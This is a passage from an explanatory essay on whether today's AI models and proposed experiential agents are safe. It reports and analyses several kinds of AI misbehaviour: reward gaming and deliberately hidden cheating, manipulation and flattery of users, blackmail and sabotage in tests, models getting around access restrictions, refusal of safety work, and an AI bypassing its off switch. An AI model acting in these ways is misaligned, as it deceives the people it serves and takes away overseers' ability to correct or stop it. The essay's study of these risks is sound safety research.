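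Even so, a failure rate just under 0.1% would allow almost 1,000 failures in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is false if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications can make misbehaviour in simulations harder to interpret. They advise evaluators to treat such misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

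Other AISI tests had a better outcome. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to take part in safety-related work. One of the two was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. So although freezing a model makes it possible to test exactly what users will get, evaluators don't always have the final version.

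In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic used evidence about its models from that summer to argue that they did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This is about as close as a developer has come to claiming that current systems are safe, but it covers only named models and one kind of danger. Anthropic left out deliberate misuse, as well as lesser faults such as flattering users and writing code that only appears to pass its tests.

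Freezing a system also has a drawback, as Silver and Sutton point out. Suppose regulators withdraw a drug because it damages the heart. An AI medical assistant whose training ended the month before will keep recommending the drug unless its software provides information about the withdrawal. The developers' tests would not have caught this, because the advice was correct when they ran them.

### Reassurance from human text

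Byrnes thinks today's language models are fairly safe because they get their behaviour from people, a reason that doesn't depend on what the models lack. He argues that pretraining turns what a network observes directly into what it does, whereas people imitate only when they want to. For example, a person who despises a skateboarder may be less likely to take up skateboarding.

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have innate social drives that make them care about others and about following norms. A pretrained model copies how such people write, including how they apologise, refuse and help. He therefore thinks that when a chatbot acts kindly, users can be reasonably confident that it isn't hiding complete indifference to whether they live or die. He doesn't extend this confidence to the agents that Silver and Sutton propose, which he expects to be callous by default.

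Byrnes's argument is better than the inference in one respect, because it gives a reason to expect capable models to behave well, not just a reason to expect models to be incapable. But human text also contains lies, threats and excuses. Byrnes himself lists exceptions, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and training by reward. He wrote in April 2025 that a small but increasing share of language models' abilities came from reward training, and that a small but increasing amount of sociopathic behaviour had come with it. Developers have since put far more effort into reward training, so by his own reasoning the argument is probably less reassuring now.

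In a comment below the essay, Byrnes predicted that companies would soon correct the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without new ideas. The record since then is mixed. According to the introduction to the Anthropic case studies, Anthropic has reported substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail. But Mythos 5 was still inventing people in July 2026.

Changes in technology would affect the two reassurances differently, so anyone reassured by today's chatbots needs to know which one they are relying on. If developers gave a pretrained model more reward training and then froze it, the inference would still apply, but Byrnes's argument would be weaker. If they instead let a gentle, mostly pretrained model learn from its users, the inference would no longer apply, though some of the human dispositions might remain.

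### Why "safe now" doesn't cover the next model

Even if every premise of the inference were true, its conclusion would hold only until somebody built a system that met the first premise. Several well-funded companies are trying to do so, including those that Silver and Sutton founded. Sutton said at MIT in May 2026 that reliable continual learning isn't available yet, and that this is the main reason he can't show large-scale examples of his OaK architecture. According to The Tech, he also said that solutions are beginning to take shape. In his July interview with 金, he gave 2040 as the industry's median estimate for the arrival of general intelligence, and said it could come ten years sooner or twenty years later. Reassurance based on the lack of continual learning could therefore stop being valid by 2030, the early end of his range.

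A successor could also be more dangerous even if it doesn't learn in use. It might be better at finding software flaws, or have access to more systems. Anthropic's 2025 report covered the models it had that summer, and by the next summer a newer model was taking offensive action against real targets. This shows how quickly a safety case for one set of models can stop applying to the most capable ones, though it doesn't refute the report, since nothing catastrophic happened.

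Current models also help to build their successors by writing code and choosing experiments for AI research. A frozen model could therefore do lasting damage by covertly sabotaging work on the safety of the next one. That is why AISI tested specifically for sabotage of safety research, and why Anthropic defined the risk in terms of contributing to later catastrophes. A model that can't cause a disaster itself might still raise the chance of one that happens years after its developers retire it.

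## Would experiential agents be more dangerous?

Silver and Sutton, who propose experiential agents, write that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks and that a safe transition will need more research. They expect people to have fewer chances to intervene when an agent pursues long-term goals by itself, and they think an agent that doesn't reason in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also see three possible benefits: an agent could change course when it upsets people, users could correct a badly chosen reward, and the time real experiments take might slow AI's improvement of itself.

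### Fewer chances to intervene

A user can decide whether to follow a chatbot's exercise plan, but an agent that books the gym and moves the user's meetings acts before anyone reviews its choices. If it takes one action every ten seconds, it takes 8,640 a day, and a supervisor who spent 30 seconds on each would need 72 hours to check them all. The supervisor would have to check a sample or trust software to pick out the worrying ones.

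Long-term goals also make each step harder to check, because a step that looks odd or unpleasant may be part of a good plan. Byrnes points out in his critique of Silver and Sutton's paper that other researchers at DeepMind, where Silver then worked, were trying to prevent strategies that people can't understand. Those researchers' method, MONA, rewards an agent only for the immediate result of each step and for an overseer's opinion of whether the step is a good idea.

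That opinion is the kind of human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to remove, but it also blocks harmful strategies that people wouldn't recognise. Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that general AI will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets this.

Investigators can currently learn a good deal about a language model from the text it writes before it acts. That is how they found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its real targets were part of an exercise. They couldn't do this with an agent that reasons in continuous numbers, one of the forms Silver and Sutton have in mind. Reward training already makes some reasoning less readable. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages, and the company found that rewarding a model for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance. Huang and Lin present Ineffable's project as an attempt to build "a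 mind that is not a copy of our own", which is a drawback for anyone who has to supervise it.

### Noticing distress and caring about it

Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could recognise when its behaviour causes concern or distress, and change that behaviour. Lifelong learning would help it detect problems that users don't report. For example, if a user never complained but slept badly after every late-night reminder, an agent that had observed them for a year could find the pattern, while a model that retained nothing from previous days would not.

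Whether the agent then does anything about it depends on its reward. Suppose a health agent earns up to 1 point for the user's fitness and loses 1 point for each complaint. Its exercise plan is hurting the user's knee, and the chance of a complaint is 50%. A gentler plan would bring this down to 10% but improve fitness less. Telling the user that the pain is normal would bring it down to 5%. The expected rewards are:

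same plan: 1.0 − 0.50 = 0.50  
gentler plan: 0.7 − 0.10 = 0.60  
same plan, with assurances about the pain: 1.0 − 0.05 = 0.95

The agent notices the user's distress but learns to talk them out of complaining. If the user's knee eventually gives way and their fitness collapses, a grounded reward will reflect that and give the agent a reason to choose the gentler plan next time, but the knee will already be damaged.

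Something similar happened in experiments by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to earn good feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Real users may be harder or easier to fool than simulated ones. But sensitivity to the individual user, which Silver and Sutton count as a safety benefit, made the manipulation possible.

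An agent that gets better at overcoming obstacles will also get better at overcoming safeguards, unless its reward treats a deliberate restriction differently from a fault. Silver and Sutton hope that an agent will learn to get around malfunctioning hardware, but a dead network connection looks much the same to an agent whether a cable has failed or an administrator has cut it off. In the cases that Anthropic described in October 2026, Claude got around access restrictions to finish its work.

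### What an agent learns from a queue

Byrnes argues that experiential agents would by default treat people with callous indifference, however much the agents learned about them. In his example, an observer sees a man called Ahmed in a queue and learns that he gets an ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. These facts give the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already likes ice cream.

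Learning what other people think and feel doesn't change this, because hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking. But most people also feel drawn to do as Ahmed does, especially if they admire him. Byrnes attributes this to the same innate social drives that make people care about others, which he thinks are part of the human brain's reward function. Nobody knows how that part works, so developers can't copy it into an agent.

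An indifferent agent could still behave well whenever doing so benefited it. Byrnes denies that an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%. He draws a comparison with attempts to teach sociopaths empathy, which he says made them better at faking empathy.

An early DeepMind experiment fits his argument. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Joel Leibo and colleagues (2017) put two agents in a small grid world to collect apples. Each could fire a beam that briefly removed the other from the game. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but learned to fire often when apples were scarce. Larger networks made agents fire more in this game and cooperate more in a hunting game that gave larger rewards for catching prey together. None of the agents were trained on human data, and they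 treated each other as each game's rewards encouraged them to. They were tiny and simple, though, so they are only a rough guide to what a much more capable agent would do.

The argument shows that experience alone doesn't supply concern for people, but it leaves open whether designers can. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, since some very capable people are also kind, and he is working on finding one. He also assumes that nearly all of an agent's behaviour would come from reinforcement learning. This assumption fits Ineffable's plan well but is a poor fit for a pretrained language model that keeps learning.

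The comments below his essay contain several replies:

- Reward training might give an agent a collection of habits and aversions, as it seems to do in people, and not a calculating pursuit of reward. Byrnes answers that a callous agent is equally dangerous either way. A lifelong learner also has a particular problem here, because a kind habit that keeps costing reward will tend to wear off.
- An agent's concern for the world may have to come from outside its own reinforcement learning, either from how its makers built it or from imitation. People got theirs from evolution and culture, according to the commenter who suggested this. If so, that is a reason to start with human data. Byrnes agrees that evolution matters, but he thinks people copy their culture because their rewards make them want to.
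- Alignment could be an ordinary engineering problem, which developers can solve by trial and error before agents are able to do irreversible harm. The commenter offered this as the reply a supporter of Silver might give. Byrnes answers that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution, and that trial and error will stop working once an agent can foresee that its programmers may switch it off and plan around them.

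The last exchange matters most because it concerns whether agents will show clear warning signs while people can still correct them. Leibo's agents did, but they had no information that anyone was watching.

Researchers also disagree about how reassuring current models should be. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a conversation between the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. One crux was whether today's AIs mostly seeming nice is much evidence of how far more powerful ones would treat people. If Byrnes is right, it is some evidence about models built from human text but almost none about agents built without it.

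### Teaching a model why

Anthropic has tested how far human values can change a pretrained model's behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional situations in which a model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option after different kinds of extra training.

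| Extra training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the ethical reasons discussed | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of examples with reasons | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate rose back to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution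 and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) was less encouraging. In it, Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Kutasov and colleagues saw the same weakness. Training on temptations like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results in separate audits. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Anthropic says it has used the better methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. That presumably includes Mythos 5, which still created fake accounts in July. The methods help, but nobody can yet predict which situations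 they will cover.

They also depend on pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned to expect of AIs from human writing, much of it science fiction. So human data caused part of the problem, which counts against Byrnes's reassurance, but text written to express better values helped fix it. An agent with no pretraining wouldn't have learned blackmail from fiction. But it also couldn't learn from a document about why blackmail is wrong until it could read, and by then it might already have firm goals.

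### Changing after the tests

To test whether the improvement would last through further training, Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small Claude model another round of reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the constitution kept their lead and continued to improve. This is encouraging for combining human values with learning from experience, but the tasks in that round rewarded harmless behaviour. A sales agent that spent years earning reward for revenue would not be rewarded for harmlessness. The researchers also say they wouldn't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

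Other experiments used later training that had nothing to do with safety. Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, trained chatbots on ordinary, harmless examples of following instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with about 5% of harmful test requests before this training and roughly 30% afterwards.

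In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The same kind of code therefore affected the model's character very differently depending on the apparent reason for writing it.

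Both experiments used brief supervised training, so they show that new learning can undo safety training but not how often a long stream of experience would do so. OpenAI came closer to training a model on experience in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o with a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and praise bad ideas. OpenAI's tests before release had generally gone well, but none of them specifically measured flattery. The company restored the previous version within days.

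An experiential agent would be harder to test and repair. If developers updated it every two hours and repeated the 3,000 clean test runs each time, they would need 36,000 runs a day. Restoring an old version would erase whatever the agent had learned since, including what its user had taught it.

One of Byrnes's commenters hopes to keep untrustworthy AIs useful by restricting what they can do. The commenter favors this approach partly because developers can always reset an AI's memory, so it never gets the chance to learn how to beat the restrictions. An agent that learns from a lifelong stream of experience can't be routinely reset. As a compromise, the agent could learn all day but use its new weights only after they had passed a set of tests overnight. This would catch some problems but delay each update by a day.

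Learning during use can also correct faults. An agent may pursue the wrong goal in a new situation because that goal happened to match the reward in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. A frozen model will keep repeating the mistake. Byrnes notes that an agent that keeps learning will usually correct it, because the reward will be lower than expected and the value function will adjust. He makes an exception for situations that the agent avoids and so never learns from. He also makes one for irreversible actions, such as an agent copying itself to another computer, and these worry him most.

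### Watching agents in a simulation

Silver sees a safety advantage in training agents inside simulations, because developers can watch how the agents treat weaker ones. They could put a strong agent next to a helpless one that has something the strong agent wants, and repeat this thousands of times without any risk to people. If the strong agent robs the weak one, the developers find out before release. Simulations can reveal real problems, as the reconstruction of the AISI incident did.

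A good test result would be harder to interpret. Anyone who had watched Leibo's agents only while apples were plentiful would have thought them peaceful. Developers would therefore have to think of the right worlds to test, including ones in which an agent gains by mistreating the weak and nobody punishes it.

People also differ from simulated agents in ways that may matter. They are much slower, speak a different language, and control the off switch. An agent's sharing food with its simulated neighbours doesn't show how it will treat a person who wants to shut it down.

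The results could become less reliable as developers act on them. Byrnes expects developers to respond to each warning sign by adjusting the training until the sign disappears, and then to congratulate themselves. They would not be able to tell whether the agent had stopped exploiting others or had only learned when not to do it.

### How strong is the physical brake?

The last safety benefit Silver and Sutton list is that progress which relies on physical experience can go only as fast as that experience can be gathered. Their example is a new drug, which needs trials that nobody can finish overnight. They suggest that this limit may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

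The strength of the brake depends on how much of a project has to happen in real time. Suppose a drug takes ten years, with two for design and eight for trials. A project to improve an AI system takes ten weeks, and only one of those is spent waiting for something physical, such as new chips. If AI makes everything else 100 times faster:

drug: 8 + 2/100 = 8.02 years  
AI project: 1 + 9/100 = 1.09 weeks

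The drug arrives about 25% faster, and the AI project about nine times faster. A hundredfold speed-up is probably unrealistic for AI research, because experiments also have to wait for computing power. But the brake is still weakest on AI research, which is the work Silver and Sutton hope it will slow. The experiments in TasteVal, for instance, ran on a computer and finished within hours.

Silver's later plan to train agents in simulation further weakens the argument that learning from experience will be slow. The length of an agent's lifetime in a simulation depends on how fast the computers run, and OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota in well under a year. If Ineffable's simulated worlds teach agents most of what they need, the delay will apply only to what they still have to learn in the real world.

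Sutton told Sequoia that any simulation is microscopic. If he is right, the need for real-world experience remains a fairly strong brake on AI progress, but Silver's agents will learn less in simulation than his company, Ineffable, hopes. If Silver is right about simulation, Ineffable could make rapid progress, but the safety benefit described in his paper with Sutton mostly disappears, so it would be inconsistent to count on both that benefit and rapid progress through simulation.

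Even Sutton's approach offers ways around the delay, because his agents would learn partly by planning, and developers could copy them. A thousand robots that each practise for a day gather almost three years of experience between them, though developers would need a way to combine what they learn. The delay therefore applies to particular experiments, such as a trial in which patients need five years of treatment, and not to learning from the physical world in general.

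### A scientist that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, accepts much of the case that experiential agents would be dangerous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals, and people would decide what to do with its answers.

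In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Bengio said the training would use much the same text as a language model's training, but with labels that separate what somebody said from what is well established, such as a proof or a measurement. If people have written thousands of documents saying that the Earth is flat, the system should look for the best explanation of why they did, which may be that they were mistaken. This approach addresses the same worry as Silver's flat-earth thought experiment without sending an agent out to investigate, though a person would still have to make any missing measurements.

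Bengio also trusts human text less than Byrnes does. He thinks language models pick up drives such as self-preservation by imitating people, and that reinforcement learning then adds unintended goals. On his account, an experiential agent pretrained on human text would have both problems.

He expects the predictor to be used first as a guardrail. Before another AI acts, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was too high. This would suit an experiential agent because software can check every action when a human supervisor can't. But the limit would have to be very strict. If an agent takes 8,640 actions a day and the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, it could let through almost one harmful action a day. Keeping the expected number below one a year would require a limit of about 1 in 3 million, and few predictors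 are accurate at such tiny probabilities.

The main practical objection has been that customers want AI that does things. Bengio now believes he can turn the predictor into an agent with the same kind of safety guarantee by having it estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and remain safe. This brings back some of the original danger, because an agent that searches thousands of plans for the best score will tend to find ones the predictor has overrated, including some it has wrongly rated safe. The guarantee also holds only if the training meets certain conditions, and it covers harm from unintended goals but not harm that users ask for.

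Wiblin notes that critics doubt the idea would be so technically solid in practice and suspect it will arrive too late to matter. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop it, plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary ones of the same size. LawZero has raised about $35 million, but a model that could compete with the best would cost billions. Ineffable's first round raised about 30 times as much as LawZero has, according to Kahn.

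## Would environmental rewards corrected by users keep such agents safe?

Bengio's Scientist AI would avoid bad goals by having no goals. Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals for years, so they need a way to correct goals that turn out to be wrong. They propose letting users do this by adjusting the agent's reward while it learns.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" sketches the proposal in a few paragraphs, as one possible approach. A neural network receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward, a single number. For a user who wants to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and a training process uses these reports to adjust the network so that it selects or combines signals better.

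Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because one process of improvement runs inside another. They give no formulas, but the two levels come to this:

agent: π_φ = arg max over π of E[r_φ]  
outer process: φ* = arg max over φ of E[user feedback on π_φ]

Here φ (phi) stands for the weights of the reward network, r_φ for the total reward it gives, and π (pi) for the agent's policy. E means the expected value, and "arg max" means the choice that makes that value largest. So the agent looks for the policy that gets the most reward from the current reward network, while the outer process looks for the network whose agent pleases the user most.

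Environmental rewards corrected by users are attractive because they need little human data. An agent that takes 8,640 actions a day can get a reward for each one, while a user who gives one rating a week is rating about 60,000 actions at once.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton add that one can also view the user's feedback as the agent's single overall objective, and r_φ as something the agent builds to pursue it. This difference matters a lot for safety. An agent on the lower level pursues steps and sleep, and the user's ratings change that objective from outside. The agent in the footnote pursues good ratings, and making the user healthy is only one way to get them.

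Even on the lower level, a far-sighted agent has reasons to care about the ratings. An agent that expects to be rewarded by whatever formula applies later gains by steering the user towards one that is easy to satisfy, while an agent that judges the future by its present formula gains by keeping the user from changing it. Silver and Sutton don't say which kind of agent they have in mind.

Silver and Sutton claim only that trial and error can often correct a misaligned reward gradually, much as people revise the goals they set for one another. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

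### A fitness tracker on a paint shaker

Byrnes's critique of the paper starts with specification gaming. One program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners drove its burning boat in circles to collect points instead of following the course. He suggests that a fitness agent could similarly attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker.

Suppose the reward network begins with this formula:

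reward = 0.5 × (steps / 10,000) + 0.5 × (hours slept / 8)

Honest coaching gets the user to walk 8,000 steps and sleep 7 hours a day. The paint shaker registers 30,000 false steps, and its noise costs the user an hour of sleep:

honest coaching: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.875 ≈ 0.84  
shaken tracker: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 1.88

The user finds the tracker on the shaker and gives a terrible rating. The outer process responds by cutting the weight on steps to 0.1 and raising the weight on sleep to 0.9:

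honest coaching: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.875 ≈ 0.87  
shaken tracker: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 0.98

Cheating still earns more reward unless the weight on steps falls below about 0.054. Below that weight, 10,000 real steps earn no more than an extra 27 minutes of sleep, so a user who asked to get fitter has an agent that mostly tries to make them sleep more. Byrnes points out that the formula might also count sleep that the agent causes by drugging the user.

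This is roughly his objection to the bi-level scheme. He pictures two big red buttons, "good" and "bad". Pressing them sets the weights on a hundred signals such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. If every setting of the weights would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous, a clever way to choose among them doesn't help.

The objection is strongest against weighted sums, but Silver and Sutton's network could learn other kinds of rule. Capping the steps at 10,000 isn't enough, because the shaker would still earn 0.88 against 0.84. But the network could learn to count steps only when the user's heart rate rises with them, which would defeat the shaker. The agent would then need another trick, such as lending the tracker and heart monitor to a neighbour who runs.

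Byrnes considers this kind of patching futile. He cites a 2016 essay on the "nearest unblocked strategy": when designers block one trick, the agent switches to the most similar one that still works. He gives many examples but no proof that the tricks never run out, and a weak agent may run out of them quickly. For example, a fitness app that can only send messages can't attach a tracker to something else. Byrnes replies that relying on what agents can't do means competing against increasingly capable opponents.

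In a follow-up essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why many researchers stopped worrying about this problem. Language models imitate people, so they usually interpret a request as a person would. A reward function is computer code, and an agent that maximises it lacks that common sense. Byrnes cites a Tetris-playing program that paused the game forever to avoid losing.

Developers could respond by putting a language model inside the reward network, where it could read "improve my fitness" and give absurd solutions a low score. That would surely catch the paint shaker. Byrnes argues that, in general, adding a learned component changes how the agent games the reward but doesn't stop it, because the agent then looks for behavior that the component scores too highly.

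### Wanting the wrong thing after the reward is right

Even if the outer process finds a reward that the agent cannot exploit, the agent could still go wrong through goal misgeneralisation. It judges its plans by its value function, which may not match the reward in a new situation.

In Byrnes's clearest example, someone who has never tried a highly addictive drug may refuse it because they don't want to become addicted, even though they would find it very rewarding. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so in effect they edit their own reward to fit what they value. Most people would admire this, but a designer who had written the reward function would see an agent turning down reward and then changing the function.

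Every correction in the bi-level scheme opens a gap of this kind for a while, because the value function still reflects the old reward. Say the user's complaint lowers the reward for shaking the tracker from 1.88 to 0.2, while honest coaching still earns 0.84. A simple agent that learns only by trying, and closes a tenth of the gap each time, would have to shake the tracker ten more times before coaching looked better:

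0.2 + 1.68 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.79

An agent with a good world model could work out the change without all those attempts. Ten more attempts do no harm if they only produce false readings, but they might if each one is a dose of the wrong medicine.

Byrnes also considers whether a flawed value function might happen to correct a flawed reward. He thinks that this is possible but unlikely, and that Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect it.

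### An agent that expects correction

Byrnes agrees that trial and error works on present agents. Developers train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like the result, switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For the burning boat, they could add rewards for passing points along the course. He expects this process to keep producing impressive and profitable agents for quite a while.

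But he thinks it will fail once agents can anticipate correction and plan around it. Such an agent might hide what it is doing while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere.

Even the fitness agent would cheat differently if it could plan ahead. Suppose it looks 100 days ahead and judges everything by its original reward. It expects the user to notice anything absurd after one day and force it to coach honestly from then on. But it could instead fake a believable 12,000 steps a day, with the same loss of sleep, and the user would never question the count.

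| Plan | Total reward over 100 days |
|---|---|
| Coach honestly | 84 |
| Fake 30,000 steps until the user notices, then coach honestly | 85 |
| Fake 12,000 steps every day | 97.5 |

A short-sighted agent goes for the 30,000 steps, which exposes its cheating on the first day. An agent that foresees correction gets more reward by cheating less. Its user sees a healthy step count and gives a good rating, so the outer process changes nothing.

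A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that specification gaming would also limit what agents can do. If AI agents doing research earn reward for papers that look good, they will write papers that look good but are wrong, and progress will stall until somebody solves the problem. Byrnes answered that people can wait before giving the reward. They could press a reward button only when they are sure they won't regret it, and have an option to undo it if they do. An agent told to earn a billion dollars would get its reward only once the money was in the bank and someone had checked how it got there.

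Environmental rewards corrected by users would be a real improvement on rating an agent by first impressions, although they would be rarer and so harder to learn from. Byrnes thinks they would work until the agent became able to seize control of the reward button. He also thinks they would fail for research on AI alignment, because wrong arguments can persuade experts, and there is no measurable result, such as a bank balance, to reveal the mistake.

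Another commenter found the more violent examples, such as an agent that forces its user to exercise on pain of death, unconvincing because human feedback would stop such behavior. The commenter expected a less obvious failure, in which an agent proposes a plan that people find convincing but that the agent doesn't think will work. This warning seems more useful for the near future, since an agent needs only words to mislead people this way.

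### Stopping the paperclips in time

Silver and Sutton apply their scheme to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up the whole Earth to make them. In their version, signs of human concern would change the reward before that happened. Silver went further in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that a system that understood people's distress would choose a different combination of signals as soon as it began to cause any. He also said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

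User corrections can keep such agents safe only if people become concerned early enough. Suppose the amount of iron the factories have used doubles every day, and people start to worry when it reaches 1% of the world's supply. Seven more doublings would take it to 128%, so they have less than a week to act, and a monthly satisfaction survey would come too late. Most physical production grows far more slowly, but an agent that spreads by copying software might grow that fast.

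Byrnes also objects that an agent can reduce the distress it measures by influencing people while its factories keep making paperclips. Similarly, a health agent could talk its user out of complaining.

### Feedback as evidence

This objection assumes that the agent aims to collect good feedback. An agent could instead treat feedback as evidence about what the person wants. It would then gain nothing from threatening someone into giving a good rating, because that rating would reveal nothing about the person's wishes.

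Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a simple case. A robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount U to a human, but the robot doesn't know U. It can act at once and bypass the human, it can switch itself off, which is worth 0, or it can announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. A rational human will let it proceed only if U is positive, so waiting has this value:

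E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worth less than acting at once, which is worth E[U], or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even though nobody has programmed it to value being switched off.

In the table, an action is worth either +10 or −10. In the last column, the human presses the wrong button one time in ten.

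| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

If the human makes mistakes, waiting is better only while the robot is less than 90% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people err less often when more is at stake, but they also conclude that a sufficiently confident robot will override a fallible human. Sometimes it should. In their example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to give a toddler an off switch on the way to preschool.

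Because an experiential agent keeps learning about its user, after five years it may be 99% sure what the user wants, and it then has little reason to wait for permission. This does no harm if the agent is right, but if it has misunderstood something, it will be confidently wrong and harder to stop. Designers could keep the agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also warn that if the agent can learn about the user's preferences from other sources, it may do better to disable its off switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

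The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows the computer's operating system version, and the AI knows which version its code was written for, but neither can tell the other. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

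| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0:

always ask: (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1  
ask only about code for version 2.0: (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75

So the best plan for both has the AI bypass the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the AI has exactly the same goals. Garber and colleagues also prove that the obvious remedies, giving the human more information or the AI less, sometimes make the AI defer less often. If the human has all the AI's information, the AI can always defer without making the outcome worse, but a health agent with years of sensor data will have a great deal of information that its user lacks.

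In these games the AI bypasses people for their own good. This is dangerous because an off switch is meant to protect people from an AI that has the wrong goal, so a designer who allows exceptions has to trust that the goal is right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop and gives it a value that doesn't depend on the task. An agent built that way shouldn't weigh the command against better exam results or more steps.

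### What happens when ratings become the reward

The best-known case of user ratings making a model behave worse is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on user ratings, one of several changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

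Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it on the strength of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. In Silver and Sutton's terms, the users, who form the top level of the scheme, had approved the bad model.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, however. Within two days of finishing the release, it saw from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Restoring the old weights could not undo what people had done on the model's advice, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

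A small bias in ratings can have a large effect on behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual training objective, which maximises reward while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting the user:

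β = 0: agrees 20% of the time  
β = 2: agrees 40% of the time  
β = 4: agrees 65% of the time

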